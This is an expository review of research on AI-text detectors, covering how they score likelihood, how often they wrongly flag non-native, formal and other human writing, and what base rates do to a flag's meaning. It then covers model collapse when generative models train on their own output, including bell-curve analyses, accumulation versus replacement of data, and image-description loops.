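*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the earlier part of a text helps to predict each token. An evaluator model scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short window of recent tokens. The gain is the difference between the two log probabilities. For example, the full text might raise the probability of a character's name from 0.1 to 0.8 and lower that of everything else from 0.9 to 0.2. If the name appears, the gain is 3 bits. The expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.97 bits,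 so the observed gain is about 1.03 bits higher. The detector adds up these deviations and divides by their expected standard deviation.

Subtracting the expected gain raised the AUROC by 33 to 36 percentage points on three benchmarks. The finished detector had an average AUROC of 0.948 and caught 79.6% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones. It was much better at telling whether a person or a model had written the first draft (0.892) than at matching one benchmark's labels for who had produced the final wording (0.655). Wang and colleagues used different benchmarks, so this detector's higher average doesn't mean it would beat their 0.871 on instructed text.

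In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) shuffle the sentences of a text and compare its perplexity before and after. Perplexity varied less across machine texts than across human texts before shuffling, but more afterward. The detector uses this change. It doesn't train a neural network, but it needs human and machine samples from the same domain to estimate what is normal. Rewriting a text, by hand or with software, can weaken any of these signals.

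### Detectors that read internal representations

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers before it computes any probabilities, and a detector can use those lists directly. The linear-probing research mentioned at the start found another kind of reduced variance in these lists. A classifier trained on them doesn't depend on it, because it can use any difference that separates the human and machine-generated examples in its training data.

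Baidya and colleagues trained five neural networks, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to tell human answers from ChatGPT's. On new texts from the same collection, their AUROC was at least 0.994, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for perplexity. RoBERTa still scored 0.976 to 0.993 when the machine answers came from five other models responding to the same kinds of question.

DeBERTa failed on the second collection, the plain-language explanations, scoring between 0.50 and 0.61 whichever model had written them. ELECTRA, a network trained on the same examples, still scored 0.91 to 0.97. Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's failure to the change of domain, but that is doubtful, because 69% of the question-and-answer pairs in the original ChatGPT collection came from the Reddit forum that supplied the second collection. Something less obvious than the subject must have differed between the two collections.

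The scores of simpler classifiers that use sentence embeddings fell less when the collection of texts changed and more when the generator changed. One trained on text by Llama 2 13B scored 0.992 on other text from that model and 0.818 on text from Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from the same developer.

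## Human writing that looks machine-made

A sign of machine origin has to be common in machine work and rare in human work. An average score such as AUROC doesn't show whose writing a detector misclassifies. Some people write predictably because they are using a second language, others because their field expects set phrases. In 2023, seven detectors flagged most of the essays by one group of non-native English writers. The leading commercial detectors now seem to flag very little human writing, but many freely available ones still flag a lot of formal human prose.

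### The 2023 test of non-native writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays. All seven flagged the same 18, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

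The two groups differed in first language, but also in age, country and the questions they answered. To isolate word choice, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the essays. When it enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, their perplexity rose and the share flagged fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the share flagged rose to 56.7%. The rise is ambiguous, because the detectors might have picked up ChatGPT's rewording. The fall is stronger evidence that word choice matters, because ChatGPT had reworded those essays too, yet fewer were flagged.

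Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference with a deadline before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). With so many papers, that p-value corresponds to a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, if the two groups were similar in size. The pattern extends beyond language tests, but it may be much weaker among professional researchers.

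### Replications and rebuttals

Several later reviews and audits agree with the 2023 result. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises an audit by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems flagged essays by English learners more often than other essays. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, covers six experiments in which detectors flagged a median of 55.7% of non-native students' writing and 3.2% of native speakers'. But reviews cover only the detector versions that their studies tested, and *Who Wrote This?* cautions that the 2023 findings may not hold for current systems.

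In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four open detectors on American school essays and found smaller gaps. Recall was 2 to 8 percentage points lower for English learners with every detector. With the most accurate detector, it was 0.77 for learners and 0.85 for other students. If recall here means the share of human essays that a detector recognises as human, this one wrongly flagged 23% of learners' essays and 15% of the others. That reading is uncertain because the paper describes scoring only human texts but also reports precision below 1, which would be impossible if every text were human and "human" were the correct label.

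*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* provides the best evidence against a continuing gap. It tests two commercial detectors on essays submitted to a master's programme from 2020 to 2022, before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of each year's essays "AI written" with high confidence, and Pangram wrongly gave its equivalent label to 0.1% or fewer. The paper reports no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

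GPTZero flagged at least one essay from about 0.8% of the applicants in those years. If half of the 7,462 applicants in the six-year study applied then, that is about 30 people, too few to rule out a modest gap between groups, though a gap as large as the one in 2023 would have shown up. The low rates also depend on using the strictest labels. When the researchers also counted Pangram's "mixed" label, it flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of essays and 6.3% to 11.9% of applicants.

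### What editing does to the score

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares 135,389 documents by non-native writers, most of them academic papers or admissions essays, with the same documents after a native-speaking editor had corrected them. This avoids comparing different groups of people. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. The table shows the share of documents from before ChatGPT that seven of the 13 detectors flagged.

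| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Average entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| DivEye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The absolute rates mean little because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's output to run from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the cutoff for each detector. The test included no machine text, so a rate near zero could also come from a detector that almost never flags anything.

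The changes after editing are more informative because the author and content stayed the same. Correcting the English made documents score as more machine-made on Fast-DetectGPT and more human on the MAGE classifier, and heavier editing generally changed the scores more. Editing by a native speaker can therefore raise the risk of a false alarm, whereas using ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary lowered it in 2023. One likely reason is that editors replace odd phrasing with usual phrasing, which is easier to predict, while Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a richer choice of words.

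Human writing is now more likely to be flagged as machine-made if a chatbot has corrected it. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment on human-written letters to journals. The detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that an AI has rewritten. Flagging a polished letter is correct by that definition, but it doesn't show that the ideas came from a machine. This matters most for non-native writers, who have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help with their English.

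A group can also face more false alarms without writing more predictably. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. After they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. Posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average, so low perplexity doesn't explain the gap. The forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic, and the detector is several generations old.

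### Formal and technical prose

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that native speakers who write formally are most at risk of having their work mistaken for machine text. At its default cutoff, Smirnov's ELECTRA-based detector flagged 70% of formal student essays and 33.5% of *New York Times* articles. It separated English learners' essays from machine text much more easily, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99.

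The share of formal human essays flagged as machine-made depended on the detector's cutoff. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of a reference collection of human answers also flagged 40% of the formal essays. A stricter cutoff flagged 5.5% of the essays and caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources. But catching 90% of text from unfamiliar generators required a much looser cutoff, which flagged 69% of formal human writing.

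Smirnov's explanation is that many detectors measure how typical a text is, when they should compare two probabilities,

p(text | machine) / p(text | human).

Suppose a legal notice has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ as machine writing and 2⁻³⁵ as human writing, and the corresponding probabilities for a diary entry are 2⁻⁸⁰ and 2⁻⁷⁵. Each is 32 times more likely as human writing, so the evidence that a human wrote it is equally strong for both. A perplexity cutoff uses only something like the probability as machine writing, which is higher for the notice, so it flags the notice.

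Scores that correct for how predictable the context is are much less likely to mistake formal human writing for machine text. When Smirnov compared a random formal human text with a random informal one, average surprisal ranked the formal text as more machine-like 67.5% of the time. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which make this correction, did so 45.4% and 32.8% of the time. A score with no preference would give 50%.

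Smirnov concludes that detectors can't stop flagging formal prose without losing the ability to recognise new generators. The admissions results are hard to reconcile with such a general claim, because GPTZero and Pangram flagged very few pre-2023 application essays, which are fairly formal, but many later ones. The claim fits open detectors better. They flagged up to 78% of human text in an audit by Jabarian and Imas, which *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also summarises.

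Technical vocabulary also makes human writing hard to tell from machine text. Human answers to biomedical questions have entropy swings much like those of machine text, and the relative measure from Wang and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.563 on this material. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags 5% of the human answers would catch about 8% of the machine ones. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes similar trouble elsewhere in academic writing. Literature reviews are especially prone to false alarms because their style is formulaic, and detectors flagged up to about 8% of human manuscripts for some types of medical informatics journal.

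Detectors can also flag human writing for reasons other than low perplexity. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a RoBERTa classifier trained on labelled examples flagged 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-generated at its default cutoff. In a map of its internal representations, formal human writing fell among the machine texts, while casual Reddit posts were separate. The few generated texts it missed were very repetitive, which suggests that it associated a varied vocabulary with machine text, the opposite of the reduced-variance rule.

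The paper describes the flagged texts as scientific abstracts in one place and as human texts from the whole collection in another. It also reports an AUROC of 1.000 in each of five subject areas. If those scores are right, a separate cutoff for each area would have removed nearly all the errors, so much of the 76.3% may come from a badly placed cutoff. The one stricter cutoff it reports, 0.9999, ended the false alarms but caught only 1.2% of machine texts.

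### Famous texts that models have memorised

A language model trained on many copies of the opening of the United States Constitution can predict almost every word. If it gives each token a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. ChatGPT's answers had a median perplexity of 6.4 under the largest evaluator that Baidya and colleagues used, so by this measure the eighteenth-century text would look far more machine-made than the chatbot's answers.

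Dividing by expected surprisal doesn't solve this. Suppose the remaining 5% of probability is spread evenly over 100 other tokens. The expected surprisal, or entropy, is then about 0.62 bits, but the surprisal of the memorised word is only 0.07 bits. The Binoculars ratio, with one model in both roles, is about 0.12, far below any sensible cutoff. The ratio is this low because the entropy includes the chance of an unlikely token, and a memorised text never contains one.

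A false flag on James Madison's writing is unlikely to cause trouble, because a web search would identify the text. The practical risk is greater for ordinary documents that quote scripture, statutes or standard contract wording, because a few passages the model has memorised can make the whole document more predictable on average. Text can also be predictable without being famous. Smirnov's detector flagged 72% of a previously unseen collection of scripted dialogue.

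### How much a flag proves

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-generated, and a detector catches 80% of the generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 80 generated essays and 45 of the 900 human ones, so 45 of the 125 flagged essays, or 36%, are innocent. In general, if a share π of essays is generated, the detector catches a share T of them and it wrongly flags a share F of the others, the innocent share of flagged essays is

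(1 − π)F / (πT + (1 − π)F).

If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were generated, the same detector would flag 16 of those and 49 human-written ones, so 75% of the flagged writers would be innocent. If 100 were generated but the false positive rate were 0.3%, as in the worst year for GPTZero's strictest label, about 3% of the flagged writers would be innocent.

An average rate can also hide differences between groups. The 45 false alarms might consist of 16 among 800 native speakers (2%) and 29 among 100 non-native speakers (29%). The overall rate is still 5%, but the non-native speakers, who are a ninth of the honest writers, receive almost two-thirds of the false accusations. Repeated testing adds to the risk, so a student who writes five essays, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one.

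### Using detectors more safely

Strict cutoffs protect honest writers but miss more machine text, and how much they miss varies greatly between products. When Jabarian and Imas capped false alarms at 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect machine text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models rarely flagged fully human documents when asked to judge authorship, and that a newer version of Pangram was rarely wrong when it reported AI prose.

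Longer texts help because random variation averages out. Quadrupling the number of tokens halves the standard error of an average score if the tokens vary independently. But a writer's habits, such as a formal style, don't average out. Smirnov found that the student essays were still over-flagged after controlling for length. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, suggests a minimum of 300 words. According to Chambers and Kelley, it reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only below that length.

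Running a text through several detectors adds less evidence than it seems to, because detectors can share a weakness. In the 2023 test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have all agreed on at most about three. A reader's judgement is a more independent check, but its quality varies. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reports that five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 articles. Admissions officers reached an AUROC of only 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels.

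Many researchers and some institutions therefore advise against treating a detector's score as proof. Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors to evaluate students, particularly non-native speakers. Wang and colleagues say that no detector, including theirs, should be the sole basis for a finding of misconduct, and that a person should review the score. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in July 2023 because of low accuracy, as *AI for scientific integrity* recounts. Chambers and Kelley report that many major universities in the United States and Britain caution their professors against automated detectors, although two-thirds of American teachers in a 2024 survey said they used them regularly.

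## What happens when models train on model output

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, which holds a growing amount of model output. If each new model learned from the previous one's output and lost a little variety, the losses could add up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this kind of decline model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The losses add up when each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but they usually level off when developers also keep the original data in the training set, unless something else narrows the data in every generation.

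### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

Suppose a researcher fits a single bell curve, the simplest generative model, to 100 data points, generates 100 new points from it, fits a second curve to those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. The points are closer on average to their own mean than to the true mean, so for n points the estimate averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

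The earlier conclusion that maximum likelihood doesn't narrow output assumed unlimited data. With limited data, each fit can have a small bias, and repeated fitting multiplies it. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (Mayer, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) argues that such biases make collapse worse. Its training method penalises any gap between parameters estimated from real data and those estimated from the model's own output.

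Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero in every run. This happens because the random errors multiply. A variance that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends at 96% of where it started. The average stays constant because a few runs have very large variances, while the variance shrinks in most runs. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by n, the median is about 13% and the average is 37%.

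The curve's centre also drifts, because each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount. In the unbiased version, the squared distance between the mean and its original value averages one original variance after 100 generations. The final curve is therefore usually too narrow and in the wrong place.

Larger samples slow all of this down. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations before the variance collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n, so a model fitted to a million points would need about a million generations. They also studied word frequencies. A word that occurs once in the original data has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample, and an absent word never returns. A word that occurs λ times survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). Over 100 generations, that lower bound is 63% for a word that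 occurs 100 times and 1% for a word that occurs once. Rare words therefore disappear first, while common ones last a long time if the model fits its data about as well as possible.

### The first experiments with text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. Its output formed an artificial collection as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran each experiment five times.

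Over the generations, more of the generated text had low perplexity under the first model, which was trained on real text. But the text also developed a longer tail of sequences that the first model would hardly ever have written, so "less variance" describes only part of the change. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity. When each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

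The result is hard to generalise because the models wrote with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and returns one of the best at the end. Beam search favours typical text even when the model's predictions are varied, so it caused some of the narrowing.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied this factor. They trained each image model from scratch, with StyleGAN2, an adversarial network, for faces and a diffusion model for handwritten digits. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, using real images as the reference.

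Each model trained only on its predecessors' images. When sampling did not favour quality, precision and recall both fell within five generations, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When sampling favoured quality, through truncation for the faces and guidance for the digits, the images stayed more realistic but recall fell faster. By the tenth generation, the digits had clustered around a single version of each numeral. Diversity was lost either way, but favouring quality hid this in individual images.

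### Replacing the data or adding to it

In these loops, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that people don't delete the old web when models add to it. They showed that test error can stay bounded when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original real data, according to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

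The bell curve shows why. Suppose the researcher keeps all the earlier points and adds 100 new ones in each generation. The first fit loses 1% of the variance, as before. The second fit uses 200 points, half of them new, and loses a quarter of 1%. The third loses a ninth of 1%. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total loss never exceeds about 1.6%. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate the exact result, which comes from Kazdan and colleagues (2025). The expected variance settles at a share

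sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of the original, which is 98.4% for n = 100. Under replacement, by contrast, the loss is 1% in every generation, without end.

Alemohammad and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a related setting. When they added model output to a fixed set of real faces, quality and diversity still fell over about six generations, though more slowly than with no real data. Only adding fresh real images in every generation kept both from declining. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) also cites work by Bertrand and colleagues showing that repeatedly fine-tuned models need not collapse if the synthetic share is low enough.

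These results conflict less than they seem. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes loops with fixed real data as levelling off at a quality no better than the first model's, so a loop can get worse for six generations and still be approaching a plateau. The paper also proposes a training method that it reports can prevent the decline.

The accumulation argument depends on technical conditions that can fail, as Zhang and Chen (2026) note in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*. Training on a pool that grows forever also takes more and more compute. Qiao and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers train on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool, which reduced collapse in experiments. Real training probably lies between the two extremes, because old human text stays available but developers choose how much of it to use.

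### Several meanings of "model collapse"

Part of the dispute is about words. Qiao and colleagues note that researchers interpret "model collapse" in a variety of ways. They mean collapsing variance, a sense they trace to Shumailov and colleagues, to Kazdan and colleagues, and to a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. Other definitions are in use as well:

| Definition of collapse | Used by | Does the accumulating bell curve meet it? |
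|---|---|---|
| The variance goes to zero | Qiao and colleagues | No, it settles at 98.4% |
| The expected distance from the real data grows with each generation | Alemohammad and colleagues | Yes, but only up to a low ceiling |
| The model loses the tails of the distribution (early collapse) | Shumailov and colleagues | Slightly |
| Performance on held-out tests gets worse | Luo and colleagues | Slightly |

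The same harmless run can therefore count as collapse in one paper and as its prevention in another.

Model collapse is also different from mode collapse. Mode collapse, seen earlier in adversarial networks and tuned chatbots, affects a single model and needs no synthetic data. Model collapse happens across generations, and it can occur even when every model is fitted as well as possible and samples without any preference for typical outputs, as in the bell curve example.

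### When each generation's output is already narrow

The two problems can reinforce each other. In their bell-curve calculation, Alemohammad and colleagues multiplied the variance of the generated points by a factor λ before each new fit. With λ = 0.9, the expected variance after ten generations is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original. Sampling from a bell curve at a temperature of 0.9 has the same effect, because it raises the curve to the power 1/0.9, which multiplies the variance by 0.9.

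Unlike estimation error, this loss doesn't shrink as the data grow. A million points per generation would lead to the same 35%. Keeping the old data slows the loss. If every generation adds an equal batch at λ = 0.9 to the pool, the pool still has about 82% of its original variance after nine rounds, compared with 39% if each batch replaces the last. But the pool's variance keeps falling very slowly, without levelling off.

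Selecting outputs has a stronger effect on variance. Qiao and colleagues analyse organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that can check synthetic data only against their own partial records. They prove that when these organisations keep the samples closest to what they already have, the variance goes to zero even if the data accumulate.

Suppose an organisation keeps the half of each batch nearest the centre. For a bell curve, that half has only 14% of the batch's variance. If each round adds a selection as large as the original set, the pool has about 15% of its original variance after nine rounds, compared with more than 98% without selection. The variance falls as a power law, quickly at first and then slowly, and ten times as many rounds would reduce it by a further factor of about seven.

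The same mathematics applies when people keep the outputs they like best, because it only requires a preferred target. It is therefore relevant to preference tuning, although selecting outputs is different from changing a model's weights. In Olmo 3, tuning left 34% to 38% of the base model's diversity. If each generation kept 38% of the previous generation's diversity, about 5% would remain after three generations. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because tuning pushes each model towards similar answers, and a model that already gives such answers has less diversity left to lose.

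None of these experiments repeatedly trains new base models on a tuned chatbot's writing, so the size of the effect for real chatbots is unknown. In the closest experiment, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on synthetic maths problems that accumulated over several rounds. The model improved at some skills that were already strong, such as handling money, and got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra. An average score could hide this split. The researchers measured skill rather than variety and had no untuned model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning speeds up collapse.

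### Losses that a variance measure would miss

Recursive training can destroy detail without reducing variance. A diffusion model's predictions become unstable just before the last step, so software usually stops slightly early, which leaves a little noise in the output. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyzes the effect of this noise over many generations. It assumes that each model's training data consists of a share α of fresh real data and a share 1 − α of the previous model's output, and that learning is otherwise perfect.

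The output then converges to a fixed mixture. A share α of it is real data smoothed once, a share α(1 − α) is smoothed twice, a share α(1 − α)² three times, and so on. The average sample has been smoothed twice if half the data is fresh, and ten times if a tenth is.

Smoothing shrinks the data slightly towards zero and adds noise, which pulls the variance towards 1, the variance of the noise. A distribution with a variance below 1 therefore becomes wider. One with a variance of exactly 1 keeps that variance but loses its shape. For example, suppose the data form two humps centred at −0.9 and 0.9, each with a variance of 0.19, so the total variance is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. If each generation stops at t₀ = 0.1, the humps stay separate for four rounds and merge in the fifth, while the total variance stays at 1. With t₀ = 0.001, they stay separate for 482 rounds.

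Fine structure disappears first, and broad features such as the mean last longer. Khelifa and colleagues also show that stopping a little later in each generation prevents the smoothing from building up, if learning is otherwise perfect. Real models also make learning errors, which the paper's analysis treats as small disturbances around the same limit.

A rare group can lose its typical members in a similar way. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds of recursive training, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting bags would not have revealed this loss, because a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags.

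Zhang and colleagues then tried to forecast such losses without running every chain of models. Each round's training set had 128 examples, a fixed mix of fresh real data and the previous model's output. They trained single models on many different mixes, recorded how much of the rare group each one reproduced, and combined these one-step results to estimate the probability that the group's core would fall below half its original share after six rounds. For nine of ten small test models, the forecasts differed from the failure rates in full chains by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round. The method estimates the risk only for a rare group that researchers have already defined, so it can't detect the loss of other groups.

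### Adding noise

Adding random noise to generated samples can be a poor way to counter any narrowing caused by recursive training. With the bags, Zhang and colleagues found that noise pushed some common examples across the boundary into the rare group and scattered the rare group's typical members, so the group's count rose while its core shrank.

The amount of noise doesn't determine the outcome either. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every sample adds the same overall variance as adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to a quarter of them. Among samples at a distance of 1 from the boundary, 15.9% cross it in the first case and 7.7% in the second. At a distance of 2, the order reverses, with 2.3% crossing in the first case and 4.0% in the second.

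Luo and colleagues add randomness while the model writes by multiplying each token's probability by its rank raised to a power α, then rescaling. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, α = 0.5 gives about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27. This makes unlikely tokens more probable without excluding any token. They report that raising the temperature, by contrast, made the wording more varied but did not reliably produce more useful training data.

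The full method also steers the model towards problems it gets wrong and keeps the questions on which its plausible answers disagree. A Qwen model with four billion parameters averaged 71.1% on four reasoning tests before training. It reached 72.9% with the full method, 71.9% after training on human data and 71.5% with a standard way of generating synthetic data. The full method's lead over the other two is therefore 1.0 and 1.4 points. A stronger outside model checked the answers for every method, and these figures don't separate the effect of the noise from that of the other steps.

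### Filtering generated text out of the training data

A developer could also try to remove model output before training. Luo and colleagues cite Drayson and colleagues (2025), who found that detecting machine text reduced collapse. Filtering a large collection is in some respects easier than judging one student's essay, because an error on a single document matters little and errors can average out.

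*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) uses this advantage by scoring whole collections of text. The software measures the variety of the vocabulary, the share of rare phrases, and how much a document's predictability differs across three small language models. It then computes how far the collection lies from a sample of text written before generative AI was common. The score ranked collections by how much machine text they contained, even when that text came from a model family not used to develop the score.

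Individual ChatGPT essays often have a larger vocabulary than human essays, although the researchers expected generated text to have a smaller one. The score partly accounts for this because it measures distance in any direction, so an unusually rich vocabulary would also raise it. False alarms on legal, clinical and programming text were four times as frequent as intended until the researchers changed how they set the cutoff.

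There is little evidence on the more important question of whether filtering improves the trained model. When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, its accuracy didn't suffer, so filtering had nothing to fix. Removing more text than was machine-generated risked harming the model. Their tests were small and used text from a single generation of models, so they are weak evidence about the effects of repeated training.

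Filtering can also narrow the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, deleting every flagged essay would lower the generated share from 10% to 2.3%. But if false alarms were as uneven as in that example, the filter would also delete a much larger share of essays written by non-native speakers than of those written by native speakers. This biases the data toward the human writing that looks most typical of human writing. Records of where and when a text was published would avoid this problem where they exist, since text from before 2020 is very unlikely to come from a chatbot.

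### Image-to-text loops

Output can also become more alike without further training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs.

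Most of the change came early, and the size of the change from one description to the next was stable after about 20 rounds. By the end, the descriptions had a cosine distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from the original prompts, so little of the starting idea was left. The runs ended in what Hintze and colleagues called "visual elevator music", such as lighthouses in storms, cathedral interiors or city streets at night. One run began with a prime minister working on a peace deal and ended with an empty, luxurious room decorated in red.

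They sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups and concluded that diversity collapses entirely, which overstates the result. The number 12 depends on a rule of thumb for deciding when extra groups stop being useful, and the same rule gave more groups, mostly 15 to 20, when they analysed each temperature separately. The groups also covered sport, food and animals as well as grand interiors. The pictures became generic and lost their connection to the prompts, but they still differed from one another.

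Part of the drift comes from the setup rather than the models. Each description depends only on the picture before it, so any detail a description leaves out is lost, and the models fill the gap with what they usually produce. Elgammal (2026) points out in *'Visual elevator music'* that people describing and redrawing pictures would lose details too. Hintze and colleagues compare the loops to experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which stories passed from person to person drifted towards what people expected to hear. They did not run a human chain on the same prompts, so their experiment can't show that machines drift faster or further than people.

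The choice of describing model mattered much more than the choice of generator. Across four describers and four generators, the describer explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the content changed from step to step, and the generator explained 0.2%. In a few longer runs, the pictures seemed stable after 100 rounds, but Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that some runs of up to 1,000 rounds suddenly switched to another generic theme after several hundred rounds.

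*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that a similar loop, started from text prompts or photographs of faces, settled quickly. From the second round onwards, the cosine similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75. This shows that each run settled, but not that different runs ended up alike.

Elgammal argues that the loops strengthen the case for cultural stagnation because the narrowing appears before any retraining, and that retraining would amplify the narrowing. The second claim is plausible, given what happens when each generation's output is already narrow, but Hintze and colleagues did not retrain any model.
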